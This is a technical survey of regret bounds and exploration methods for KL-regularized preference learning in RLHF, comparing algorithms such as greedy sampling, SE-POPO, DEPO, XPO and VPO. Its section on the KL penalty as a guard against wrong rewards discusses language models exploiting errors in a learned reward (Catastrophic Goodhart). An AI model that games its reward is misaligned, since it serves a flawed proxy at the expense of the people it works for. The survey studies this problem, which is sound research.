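$$\frac{D^2 e^{B} \log N}{\beta^2} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{e^{B} \log N}{\beta\, \varepsilon}.$$

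$N$ is the number of candidate reward functions distinguishable at the required precision, and $B$ is the largest possible reward. $D^2$ measures how badly the reference policy covers the possible responses. It is the largest ratio of an estimate's squared error on any one response to its average squared error on responses from the reference policy. If the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features, a suitable reference policy can reduce $D^2$ to about $d$. The factor $e^B$ comes from the flat ends of the sigmoid. It is about 2.7 when $B = 1$ and about 22,000 when $B = 10$.

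The fast rate appears only when the second batch is larger than the first, which happens when $\varepsilon$ is below $\beta/D^2$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $D^2 = 50$, this threshold is 0.002. For coarser targets, most of the labeling cost comes from the first batch, whose size doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. Even so, collecting data in two rounds fits the way developers buy labels much better than updating the model after every duel.

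Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For $\varepsilon$ below 1/256 and $\beta$ below 1/4, every algorithm faces some preference problem on which it needs at least the order of

$$\min\left\{\frac{\log N}{\beta\,\varepsilon},\; \frac{\log N}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}$$

comparisons. The two terms are equal at $\beta = \varepsilon$. For a target of $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ brings the bound down from a million to 10,000, times $\log N$. A penalty of 0.001 or less gives no reduction. So the benefit depends on the penalty being large compared with the accuracy that the developer wants.

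Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, find the same switch in cumulative regret. In their problem, the algorithm chooses among $K$ options and observes noisy rewards directly, which is simpler than learning from duels. If $\beta$ is at least $\sqrt{K/T}$, the best achievable regret is of order $K \log T/\beta$, up to another logarithmic factor. For smaller $\beta$, the best achievable regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$, the same as with no penalty.

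This is because $t$ rounds cannot reliably separate rewards that differ by less than about $\sqrt{K/t}$. Confusing them can add that much regret per round without a penalty, but only about its square divided by $\beta$, or $K/(\beta t)$, with one. The second rate is smaller once $\beta$ exceeds $\sqrt{K/t}$, which for 100 options is 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after a million. Any fixed $\beta$ therefore reaches the fast regime eventually, but a smaller $\beta$ takes longer.

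Ji and colleagues simulated four options for a million rounds and took the worst regret over many reward gaps. Without a penalty, regret followed the $\sqrt{T}$ curve. With a penalty, its growth slowed over time, and stronger penalties slowed it sooner. The weakest penalty tested, $\beta = 0.002$, is exactly the threshold for four options and a million rounds.

### Greedy sampling

Bandit algorithms usually need a way to explore responses that look bad but have seldom been in a duel. The standard method is optimism, which adds a bonus to a response's estimated reward when the estimate is uncertain. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses such a bonus and proves the first $\log T$ bound for online learning with the KL penalty. However, computing the bonus generally requires optimizing over all candidate reward functions in every round, which is impractical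 for a language model.

Wu and colleagues leave out the bonus. In each round, they sample the first response from $\pi_t$, the optimal policy for the current reward estimate, and the second from the reference policy. They call this greedy sampling because the algorithm uses its reward estimate unadjusted.

Without a penalty, this could fail badly. The policy would put all its probability on the apparent best response and might never write the real one again. The penalty prevents that. Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and recall that $\eta = 1/\beta$. For any policy that is optimal for some such reward function,

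$$e^{-\eta} \le \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = \frac{e^{\eta r(y)}}{Z} \le e^{\eta}.$$

The numerator lies between 1 and $e^{\eta}$, and so does $Z$, because it is an average of such numerators. Every response with positive probability under the reference policy therefore keeps positive probability, and none becomes more than $e^{\eta}$ times as likely as it was under that policy.

This lemma connects the data to the regret. The loss in a round is at most $1/\beta$ times the variance of the error $\delta$ under the in-between policy, which the algorithm never samples from. That variance is at most the average squared difference between the error on a response from the in-between policy and the error on a response from the reference policy. The algorithm's duels measure this average, except that their first response comes from $\pi_t$ instead of the in-between policy. Since $\pi_t$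 and the in-between policy both stay within a factor of $e^{\eta}$ of the reference, no response is more than $e^{2\eta}$ times as likely under one as under the other. An estimate that fits the recorded duels therefore also has a small loss, up to a factor of $e^{2\eta}$.

Wu and colleagues use this argument to get $\log T$ regret under the Bradley-Terry model. It also works for the general preference model, with a Nash policy in place of $\pi^*$. When the comparisons are collected in advance, the same greedy method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ of them, provided the data cover the responses that the reference policy writes. The argument needs a partner that can write every response, and it can fail if the partner is badly chosen.

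### An exponential in $1/\beta$

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, work out the dependence on $\eta$ in full. They show that under the Bradley-Terry model greedy sampling has a regret of order

$$\eta\, e^{2\eta} \log T \,\log(NT/\delta_0),$$

where $\delta_0$ is the probability that the bound fails. Take $\beta = 0.02$ with rewards between 0 and 1. This is not a strange choice, because it charges a policy only 0.14 of reward for committing to a response that the reference writes once in 1,000 times. Then $\eta$ is 50, $e^{2\eta}$ is about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$, and the factor in front of the logarithms is about $1.3 \times 10^{45}$. The loss in a single round can never exceed 2, so the bound is worse than that trivial limit for any run shorter than about $10^{45}$ duels.

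*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* shows that optimistic algorithms avoid the exponential. If the bonus makes every estimate too high, the average squared error under the in-between policy is no larger than under $\pi_t$. Since the algorithm samples from $\pi_t$, the proof doesn't have to compare two policies, which removes the factor of $e^{2\eta}$. For duels under the Bradley-Terry model, Wang and colleagues give an optimistic algorithm with regret of order $\min\{\eta d, \sqrt{dT}\}$, up to logarithms. Here $d$ is the eluder dimension, which roughly counts the duels whose outcome the earlier duels leave uncertain. With $\eta = 50$, $d = 100$ and a million rounds, the minimum is 5,000.

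The greedy bound has an advantage of its own, because it doesn't contain $d$, which can be very large for a rich class of reward functions. Leaving out constants, it is the better bound when $e^{2\eta}\log T$ is smaller than $d$. For a million rounds the comparison looks like this:

| $\beta$ | $\eta$ | Greedy factor $\eta e^{2\eta}$ | Greedy bound is better if $d$ exceeds about |
|---|---|---|---|
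| 1 | 1 | 7.4 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 110 | 750 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 110,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.02 | 50 | $1.3 \times 10^{45}$ | $4 \times 10^{44}$ |

Wang and colleagues compared greedy sampling with the optimistic method on a tiny problem with three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions, where the algorithm observed rewards directly. Over 5,000 rounds, greedy sampling had much lower regret at small and moderate $\eta$. At large $\eta$ the greedy policy sometimes stayed on a bad response, and the optimistic method had lower regret. This ordering agrees with the theory, but the theory cannot explain the size of the greedy advantage, since at $\eta = 10$ the factor $\eta e^{2\eta}$ is about five billion, a million times the number of rounds.

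In simulations by Wu and colleagues with duels, six responses and $\eta = 1$, greedy sampling did slightly worse than optimism. Wang and colleagues found the opposite at the same $\eta$. Both problems are very small, so neither result settles which method would work better for a language model.

Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary, and there is reason to suspect that it is mostly an artifact of the proof. A response's probability rises by the full factor of $e^{\eta}$ only if its reward is 1 and nearly everything else the reference policy generates has reward 0. If a tenth of the reference policy's responses are as good as that one, its probability can rise at most tenfold, whatever $\eta$ is. Until someone settles the question, the case for greedy sampling with a weak penalty rests on simulations and on the general argument that the policy remains random.

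### What the optimum gives up in reward

Users of the deployed policy see its responses and never its KL divergence, so it matters how much plain reward $\pi^*$ gives up. Let $y^*$ be the best response. A policy that always writes $y^*$ has a KL divergence of $\log(1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^*))$ and scores $r(y^*) - \beta \log(1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^*))$. The optimum scores at least as much. Its reward is at least as high as its score, because the penalty only subtracts. Therefore

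$$r(y^*) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] \;\le\; \beta \log \frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^*)}.$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 2.30 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.23 at $\beta = 0.1$. The actual shortfalls are 0.94 and 0.0001, so the bound holds but is loose.

The bound is even looser for long responses. If a response has 200 words and the reference policy gives each of them a probability of one half, the logarithm is 139. Even at $\beta = 0.02$, the bound would be 2.8, which is useless for rewards between 0 and 1. Counting all the good responses together can give a tighter bound. Let $G$ be the set of responses whose reward is within $\gamma$ of the best. A policy that samples from the reference but keeps only responses in $G$ has a KL divergence of $\log(1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(G))$, so by the same argument the shortfall is at most $\gamma + \beta\log(1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(G))$. If 1% of the reference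 policy's responses are within 0.05 of the best, the shortfall at $\beta = 0.02$ is at most about 0.14. The reward lost to the penalty thus depends on how often the reference policy already writes a good response.

A developer can close the gap by shrinking $\beta$, but this removes the fast rate. To guarantee a shortfall of order $\varepsilon$ in plain reward, $\beta$ must be about $\varepsilon/L$, where $L = \log(1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^*))$. The number of comparisons for the fast rate, $\log N/(\beta\varepsilon)$, then becomes $L \log N/\varepsilon^2$, which depends on $\varepsilon$ in the same way as the number needed without a penalty.

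The same thing happens to cumulative regret. In the setting of Ji and colleagues, the total shortfall in plain reward over $T$ rounds is at most about

$$T\beta L + \frac{K\log T}{\beta},$$

where the first term comes from aiming at $\pi^*$ instead of the best response and the second from not yet having found $\pi^*$. The choice of $\beta$ that makes the sum smallest gives a total of order $\sqrt{KLT\log T}$, so the $\sqrt{T}$ is back. Ji and colleagues themselves caution that an algorithm with logarithmic regret under the penalized objective may do poorly on ordinary regret.

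With $\beta$ fixed, the two measures can rank models in opposite order. Over 1,000 rounds of the example at $\beta = 1$, a model that follows $\pi^*$ has zero regularized regret but falls 936 short in plain reward, while a model that always writes A has a regularized regret of 1,070 and no shortfall in reward.

### The penalty as a guard against wrong rewards

Developers accept this shortfall because the reward they train on is an estimate, and Zhao and colleagues note that the comparisons used to produce it cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses.

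Suppose that in the example few people saw A, which the reference policy writes only 10% of the time, and that A's true reward is −2 instead of the estimated 2. The developer still computes the optimum for the estimated rewards. The table gives the true average reward of the resulting policy.

| Policy | If the estimates are right | If A is really worth −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.10 |
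| Optimum at $\beta = 2$ | 0.76 | −0.04 |
| Optimum at $\beta = 1$ | 1.06 | −0.31 |
| Optimum at $\beta = 0.5$ | 1.59 | −1.05 |
| Optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ | 2.00 | −2.00 |

A strong KL penalty prevents most of the possible damage, but also most of the possible gain. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call this protection the main purpose of the penalty in RLHF. They cite earlier experiments in which a model's true quality began to fall once its KL divergence from the starting model grew too large, even though the learned reward kept rising.

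Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, quantify both sides of the trade. Their main result follows quickly from the identity for suboptimality. Applied to the reference policy, the identity gives $J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Moving the penalty term of $\pi^*$ to the other side gives the exact gain in reward from training:

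$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r] = \beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi^*)\big].$$

In the example at $\beta = 1$, the two divergences are 0.297 and 0.268, and they add up to the increase in reward from 0.50 to 1.06.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show how to estimate this gain before training, using only samples from the reference policy and their rewards. When the developer optimizes a learned reward instead of the true one, the loss in true reward grows with the learned reward's error and with $1/\beta$. Besides strengthening the penalty, the developer can average $n$ separately learned rewards, which under mild assumptions reduces this loss at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

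The regret theorems also assume that an algorithm can compute the exact optimal policy for any estimated reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested two widely used training algorithms, PPO and GRPO, on one safety task and one summarization task, and both fell well short of the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence. A much simpler method, which samples several answers and returns the one with the highest reward, came close to the optimum, but it has to generate all those answers for every prompt. In a real training run, some of the suboptimality therefore comes from imperfect optimization, and collecting more comparisons won't remove it.

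The guard can also fail, and Kwa and colleagues show that this depends on how often extreme errors occur in the learned reward. Suppose the learned reward of a random answer from the reference policy exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, a heavy-tailed distribution. The reference policy then writes answers with a reward near 1,000 about once in a million times. A model that writes them once in 1,000 times raises its average learned reward by about 1, with a KL divergence of only about 0.006. With rewards near a million, the same gain requires a KL divergence of only about 0.00001. If the high rewards are errors, the model appears to improve with almost no KL divergence, while its true quality hardly changes. With a light-tailed distribution, where the probability is $e^{-t}$, the first change would require a KL divergence of about 0.99.

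Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if quality has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to it. They consider it unlikely that real errors are unrelated to quality. They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. One check used 16,000 sequences that a chat model wrote. In another, they searched for token sequences with very high rewards. The chat model was so unlikely to write the best one that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the chat model, for a reward gain of less than 0.03. Clipping the reward to a fixed range also rules out the catastrophic case, and the regret theorems already assume bounded rewards.

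Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* that models can exploit errors in the learned reward even under a KL penalty, and that researchers have begun to replace the KL divergence with other measures of distance, some of which are more robust. They prove $\log T$ regret for a broad family of these penalties, using an optimistic algorithm that draws the comparison response from the previous round's policy. The fast rate therefore extends beyond the KL divergence. It comes from the penalty's curvature around the optimum, so small deviations add little regret.

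This defense of the penalty doesn't match the regret that theorists bound, because $J$ uses the true reward $r$, which needs no insurance against estimation errors, and still deducts the penalty. As comparisons accumulate, the reward estimate improves and the insurance becomes less necessary, so a developer who wants only insurance should lower $\beta$ over time and accept the slower rate. A constant $\beta$ makes sense if staying near the reference policy is valuable in itself. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe such a reason when they treat the KL divergence as a proxy for how much of the original model's general ability survives training. If the developer cares about that, regularized suboptimality is the right quantity to minimize, and $\beta$ should reflect how much reward the developer would give up to keep those abilities.

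## Reward regret, preference regret and the comparison partner

When regret counts only the policy's responses, the choice of comparison partner adds no regret. The partner still matters because it determines how informative each label is. Suppose the algorithm has to find out which of two responses the policy could write, with rewards 8 and 7, is better. Against a partner with reward 0, the better response wins with probability 0.9997 and the other with probability 0.9991, a difference of about 0.0006. Against a partner with reward 7, the probabilities are 0.731 and 0.5, a difference of 0.231.

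| Reward of the partner | Wins of the response worth 8 | Wins of the response worth 7 | Difference | Duels per response to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9997 | 0.9991 | 0.0006 | 33,800 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.953 | 0.029 | 650 |
| 6 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.150 | 120 |
| 7 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.231 | 75 |

The last column gives the number of duels at which the difference between the two win rates reaches three standard errors. With the worst partner, the algorithm needs about 450 times as many labels as with the best one. (A partner worth 15 would be exactly as bad as one worth 0, because both responses would lose almost every duel.)

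### Scoring the policy by its wins

Reward regret is the sum over rounds of $r(y^*) - r(y)$, where $y$ comes from the policy $\pi_t$. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) introduces preference regret, which replaces the two rewards with probabilities of beating a partner's response $y'$:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_{\mathrm{pref}}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[P(y^* \text{ beats } y') - P(y \text{ beats } y')\big].$$

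Neither sum includes the KL penalty. If the partner always writes $y^*$, each term of preference regret is the margin used in the older dueling-bandit definitions. Otherwise, preference regret depends on the partner's responses. For example, a policy that always writes the response with reward 7 has a reward regret of 10,000 after 10,000 rounds. Its preference regret is 2,311 against a partner whose responses have reward 7, but only about 6 against one whose responses have reward 0.

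Preference regret is a natural measure for a developer who wants to know how often a model beats a particular rival. It is informative about quality only if the rival is good, because any decent policy has almost no preference regret against a very weak one.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two shortfalls are related exactly. There is some $u$ between $r(y)-r(y')$ and $r(y^*)-r(y')$, the leads that the two responses have over the partner, such that

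$$r(y^*) - r(y) = \frac{P(y^* \text{ beats } y') - P(y \text{ beats } y')}{\sigma'(u)}, \qquad \frac{1}{\sigma'(u)} = e^{u} + 2 + e^{-u}.$$

As with margins, preference regret is at most a quarter of reward regret. Bounding reward regret by preference regret introduces the factor $1/\sigma'(u)$, which is 4 when the lead is zero, about 150 when it is 5 and about 3,000 when it is 8. In the worst case, the factor is of order $e^{R_{\max}}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible difference in reward.

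Large reward gaps are common in practice. If a question has one correct answer and labelers choose it over a wrong one 99.9% of the time, the reward gap is 6.9 and the factor is about 1,000.

### Why a good partner removes the exponential

The exponential factor appears only when the policy's response is well ahead of the partner's. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* proves a preference-to-reward lemma for the other case. If $r(y) - r(y') \le 1$ and $R_{\max} \ge 1$, then

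$$r(y^*) - r(y) \le 20\, R_{\max}\, \big[P(y^* \text{ beats } y') - P(y \text{ beats } y')\big].$$

The proof has three cases. Since $y$ is at most 1 better than the partner's response, it wins at most 73% of the time.

- If $y^*$ wins more than 80% of the time, the two win probabilities differ by at least 0.05. The shortfall in reward cannot exceed $R_{\max}$, which is $20 R_{\max} \times 0.05$.
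- If $y$ wins less than 45% of the time, the difference is again at least 0.05, because $y^*$ wins at least half its duels against anything.
- Otherwise both leads over the partner lie between −0.5 and 1.5. The sigmoid's slope there is at least 0.149, so the shortfall in reward is at most 6.7 times the difference in win probability.

A bound of this kind must include the factor $R_{\max}$, because win probabilities can differ by at most 1 no matter how large the shortfall is.

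The lemma's condition compares the partner with the policy, so the partner doesn't have to be good in absolute terms. Early in training, when the policy is no better than the reference policy, the reference policy is an adequate partner. It becomes a poor one once the policy is much better, so the partner has to improve along with the policy.

### SE-POPO

SE-POPO, the algorithm built on this lemma, replaces the partner at intervals:

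1. The reference policy serves as the partner for the first $T$ rounds.
2. In each of these rounds, the algorithm shows one response from the current policy and one from the partner. It then picks the reward function that best combines two things, a good fit to the labels and a high predicted win rate against the partner for the policy optimal under that function. That policy is the next one.
3. After $T$ rounds, a random mixture of the interval's policies becomes the new partner.
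4. The algorithm repeats this for about $R_{\max}$ intervals and returns the mixture from the last one.

Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 8, the first partner writes a response worth 0, and each interval is long enough to reduce the preference shortfall to 0.05. The best response beats the first partner 99.97% of the time, so the new policy must win at least 94.97% of the time. If the new policy always writes the same response, that response must be worth at least 2.9. If the algorithm replaces the partner with the new policy after each interval, the same reasoning guarantees at least 5.8 after the second interval, 7.5 after the third and 7.8 after the fourth. To guarantee 7.8 with the original partner alone, the algorithm would have to reduce the preference shortfall to about 0.00008, 650 times smaller.

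The formal guarantee starts from the preference regret in one interval, which is of order $\sqrt{dT}$ up to logarithms, plus a term that vanishes when $\beta$ is small enough. Here $d$ is the number of features that determine the win probabilities. This bound does not depend on $R_{\max}$, but converting it to reward adds three factors of $R_{\max}$. One comes from the lemma, one from errors that accumulate over $R_{\max}$ intervals, and one from the prompts on which the final partner is still poor, where the loss can be as large as $R_{\max}$. The final shortfall is of order $R_{\max}^3\sqrt{d/T}$, and reaching a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ takes about $dR_{\max}^7/\varepsilon^2$ duels over all intervals.

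A factor of $R_{\max}^7$ is large, but the earlier bound grew exponentially. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, had proved a bound on the shortfall with a factor of $e^{2R_{\max}}$, which becomes $e^{4R_{\max}}$ in the number of duels. They called this exponential dependence an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model. At $R_{\max} = 2$, $R_{\max}^7$ is 128 and $e^{4R_{\max}}$ is about 3,000. At $R_{\max} = 8$, they are about 2.1 million and $8 \times 10^{13}$.

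However, the main SE-POPO theorem assumes that the win probabilities are linear in the $d$ features. This assumption is demanding when rewards are spread widely, because the sigmoid is far from linear over a wide range. An appendix replaces $d$ with a more general measure of complexity, which could be large.

### DEPO and the return of the exponential

DEPO, the algorithm by Zhang and colleagues, also aims to minimize preference regret and uses a copy of the policy, refreshed every $H$ rounds, as the comparison partner. It assumes that rewards, not win probabilities, are linear in the features.

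The algorithm represents each response as a vector taken from inside the language model, and each duel as the difference between the two responses' vectors. It accumulates these differences in a matrix, which it uses to compute the bonus for each pair. The bonus is large for a pair whose difference points in a direction that earlier duels seldom covered, and small for a pair similar to many earlier ones.

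DEPO's preference regret is of order $e^{O(S)} d\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithms and a smaller term, where $S$ bounds the size of the weights in the reward function. The exponential factor reappears because DEPO measures uncertainty in the reward gap, which is hard to estimate where the sigmoid is flat. Part of SE-POPO's improvement may therefore come from its assumption about win probabilities rather than its choice of comparison partner.

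Zhang and colleagues also give a bound that replaces $d\sqrt{T}$ with $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$ and adds a term that doesn't grow with $T$, where $\gamma$ measures how evenly the duels cover all $d$ directions. Their own assumptions rule out the improvement they claim for diverse data. The difference vectors have length at most 1, so their average squared length, which is at least $d\gamma$, is also at most 1. Hence $\gamma \le 1/d$, and $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$ is never smaller than $d\sqrt{T}$, so any advantage of DEPO must show up in experiments.

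### Earlier algorithms and their partners

Three algorithms from 2024 use simpler comparison partners and explore without estimating uncertainty. Each chooses a reward function that fits the labels and also gives a high KL-regularized score to the policy that is optimal under it. If that score is accurate, the policy is good; otherwise, labels on the policy's responses should reveal the error.

The promised score depends on the zero point of the rewards, which win probabilities leave open. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, supply one with a calibration policy, whose average reward they set to zero. The promised score is $\beta \log Z$, where $Z$ is the rescaling constant in the formula for the optimal policy. Averaging the logarithm of that formula over the calibration policy's responses gives

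$$\beta \log Z = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Predicting a high score is therefore the same as making the calibration policy's responses less probable. In code, this adds one term to the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. DPO doesn't need one because the formula for the optimal policy can be solved for the reward.

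The algorithms differ in their partners:

- VPO, by Cen and colleagues, draws both responses from the current policy.
- XPO, by Xie and colleagues, draws the partner's response from the reference policy, which also serves as the calibration policy. Its guarantee extends to any other fixed partner, and to a random choice among past policies.
- SELM, by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, measures optimism relative to the reference policy. In practice it takes a response from the latest model, ranks it with two responses already in a dataset, and keeps the best and worst of the three. This tends to widen the gap between the two, which makes the label less informative about fine differences.

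Xie and colleagues also show why some bonus is necessary. In a problem with only two responses, a loop that applies DPO to pairs from the current policy can miss the better response for about $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds if the reference policy rarely produces it. This is about 260 rounds at $\beta = 0.02$ and 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$, so the delay for this loop can grow exponentially in $1/\beta$.

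### Two ways to waste exponentially many duels

A bonus does not help if the duels do not test the optimistic estimates it produces. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove this for both simple choices of partner, each time with one prompt and three responses, D, E and F. In both problems, $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward the algorithm allows.

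VPO draws both responses in a duel from its optimistic policy. In this example, response D is worth 1, and responses E and F are worth 0. The calibration policy writes D more than half the time. The reference policy writes all three equally often, so VPO's first duel leaves out D with probability 4/9. The labels then contain no information about D, and the reward function with the highest promised score sets D to 0 and the better of E and F to $r_{\max}$. The next policy writes D with probability at most $1/(2 + e^{r_{\max}/\beta})$ and almost always produces another duel without D.

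Such a duel cannot show whether either is better than D, so the algorithm stays optimistic about both. With probability at least 0.16, the policy's regularized score is at least 0.5 below the best in every round from the second to about round $\tfrac12 e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$, which is about 11,000 when $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

The example depends on an odd calibration policy that mostly writes the best response while the policy being trained avoids it. The example does not cover calibration with the reference policy, which writes D only a third of the time. However, Xie and colleagues remark that drawing both responses from the current policy can fail for small $\beta$, even if the reference policy covers the good responses.

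**A fixed, poor partner.** D now has reward 0, E has reward $r_{\max}$ and F has reward $r_{\max} - 2$. The reference policy generates E and F with probability $1/\kappa$ each, and D otherwise. Like XPO, the algorithm compares a response from the optimistic policy with one from the reference policy. If $\kappa$ is large, the reference response is nearly always D, which E and F both beat almost every time. The algorithm therefore assigns both the maximum reward, generates them equally often and never learns that E is better by 2.

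Li and Yan prove that with probability at least 1/64 this lasts for $\min\{\kappa, \tfrac12 e^{r_{\max}}\}$ rounds. The delay is thus exponential in $r_{\max}$ only if the reference policy's chance of writing a good response is exponentially small. With $r_{\max} = 10$ and $\kappa = 10{,}000$, the delay is 10,000 rounds. Their proof guarantees a shortfall of at least 0.01 per round, but the actual shortfall can be much larger. At $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that divides its responses equally between E and F falls short by 0.93.

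Li and Yan address this by comparing one response from the previous policy, $\pi_{t-1}$, with one from the current policy, $\pi_t$. The algorithm also updates the calibration policy in every round. Since $\pi_t$ favors responses whose advantage over those of $\pi_{t-1}$ is uncertain, comparing the two reduces that uncertainty directly. The comparison partner, $\pi_{t-1}$, also improves over time, so it doesn't become too easy to beat.

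The regret, which includes the KL penalty, is at most of order

$$\tau + \kappa^{\beta}\, T^{\frac{\beta+1}{\beta+2}},$$

times a polynomial in the number of responses, $r_{\max}$ and $\log T$. Here $\tau$ defines a strong human preference, as a ratio of $e^{r}$ between two responses. When people strongly prefer one response to another, the reference policy may write the worse one at most $\kappa$ times as often as the better one. With $\kappa = 10{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor $\kappa^\beta$ is only 2.5.

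The exponent of $T$ approaches 1/2 as $\beta$ approaches zero and is 2/3 at $\beta = 1$. Over a million rounds, $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$ is about 1,400 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 10,000 at $\beta = 1$. A stronger penalty therefore worsens this bound, although it improves the fast rates for KL-regularized suboptimality. Li and Yan conjecture that removing the exponential factors inevitably makes regret grow faster with $T$. The conjecture can hold only for wide reward ranges, since the optimistic algorithm of Wang and colleagues has logarithmic regret with no exponential in $1/\beta$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

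The result covers a single prompt with a finite list of responses, and the polynomial includes the square of the list's length. Li and Yan argue for a way to choose comparison partners but ran no experiments, so nobody yet knows whether their method works on a language model.

| Algorithm | Comparison partner | Main weakness in theory |
|---|---|---|
| VPO | Current policy | May never make the comparison it needs |
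| XPO | Reference policy | Uninformative once the policy is far ahead |
| SE-POPO | Mixture of policies from the last interval | Assumes linear win probabilities |
| DEPO | Copy of the policy, refreshed every $H$ rounds | Exponential in the size of the reward weights |
| Li and Yan | Previous policy, shown beside the current one | One prompt and a short list of responses |

### What the experiments measured

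The SE-POPO and DEPO experiments both start from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had learned to imitate example answers. Another model supplies the preference labels, and training consists of three large batches. The baselines are DPO repeated on each batch and XPO. Zhang and colleagues report these scores after the third batch, including those for POPO, the routine that SE-POPO runs within each interval:

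| Method | Win rate on held-out prompts (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 10.2 | 7.66 |
| DPO | 72.5 | 36.1 | 8.29 |
| XPO | 72.9 | 38.2 | 8.21 |
| POPO | 73.2 | 40.1 | 8.38 |
| DEPO | 74.1 | 41.6 | 8.45 |

The SE-POPO paper reports nearly identical numbers for the first three methods. AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench are public tests in which a different AI judge rates a model's answers. The AlpacaEval scores here correct for answer length, which is useful because the bonuses in XPO and POPO encourage longer answers.

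These scores measure the quality of the trained model. They are not regrets, because the best response to each prompt is unknown and nothing is summed over rounds. A policy could score well even if its training run had high preference regret.

The differences between the exploration methods are also small. Xie and colleagues caution that training runs with different random seeds can differ by 3 to 4 points in win rate on chat benchmarks. DEPO leads POPO by 1.4 points on AlpacaEval, and POPO leads XPO by 1.9. The strength of SE-POPO's bonus was also chosen by performance on AlpacaEval, the test with the largest gains. The advantage over plain DPO is more convincing, at 4 to 5.5 points.

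Zhang and colleagues found a clearer benefit in programming. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter coding model, on pairs of programs, labelling the one that passed more tests as preferred. On medium problems from LiveCodeBench, DEPO raised the share solved at the first attempt from 3.8% to 18.8%, while the other three methods reached between 14.5% and 15.2%. On hard problems, DEPO raised it from 6.9% to 9.7%, and the best of the other methods reached 9.4%.

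None of these results tests the comparison partners that the theorems recommend. In the main experiments, SE-POPO and DEPO draw both responses from the current policy, as VPO does, so the experiments test the bonus instead. The failure that Li and Yan describe may not have time to occur with three batches of many prompts and a model that still answers fairly randomly. Two responses from the same policy also tend to be close in quality, as the preference-to-reward lemma requires.

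The SE-POPO paper tested the effect of the partner separately by training models with DPO on either two responses from the current policy or one from the current policy and one from the starting model. After the third batch, the two models beat the starting model 91.2% and 89.4% of the time, and their average rewards were −0.02 and −2.63. (The paper prints these two rewards in the opposite order, which contradicts its discussion and main results.) In a similar test by Zhang and colleagues, the win rates were 92.5% and 91.7%, and the average rewards were 0.21 and −2.63. In both tests, a large difference in reward produced only a small difference in win rate, as expected from the sigmoid when the opponent is weak.

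## Duality gaps when no single reward explains the preferences

Suppose people prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. Average, strong and weak regret all measure the distance to a best response, but no best response exists here because each response loses 70% of its duels against one of the others.

If we fit a hidden reward anyway, the result depends on which duels took place. If the algorithm shows each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards are all equal, and the fitted model predicts an even chance in every duel. If it mostly shows A beside B and B beside C, the fit ranks A first, and training moves the language model towards A, which loses to C 70% of the time. Another benchmark, from game theory, compares a policy with other policies instead of with a best response.

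### The preference game

Let $P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi')$ be the average probability that a response from policy $\pi$ beats a response from policy $\pi'$ to the same prompt. In the preference game, two players each choose a policy, and each player's payoff is the probability that their policy beats the other's. A Nash policy is one that no other policy beats more than half the time.

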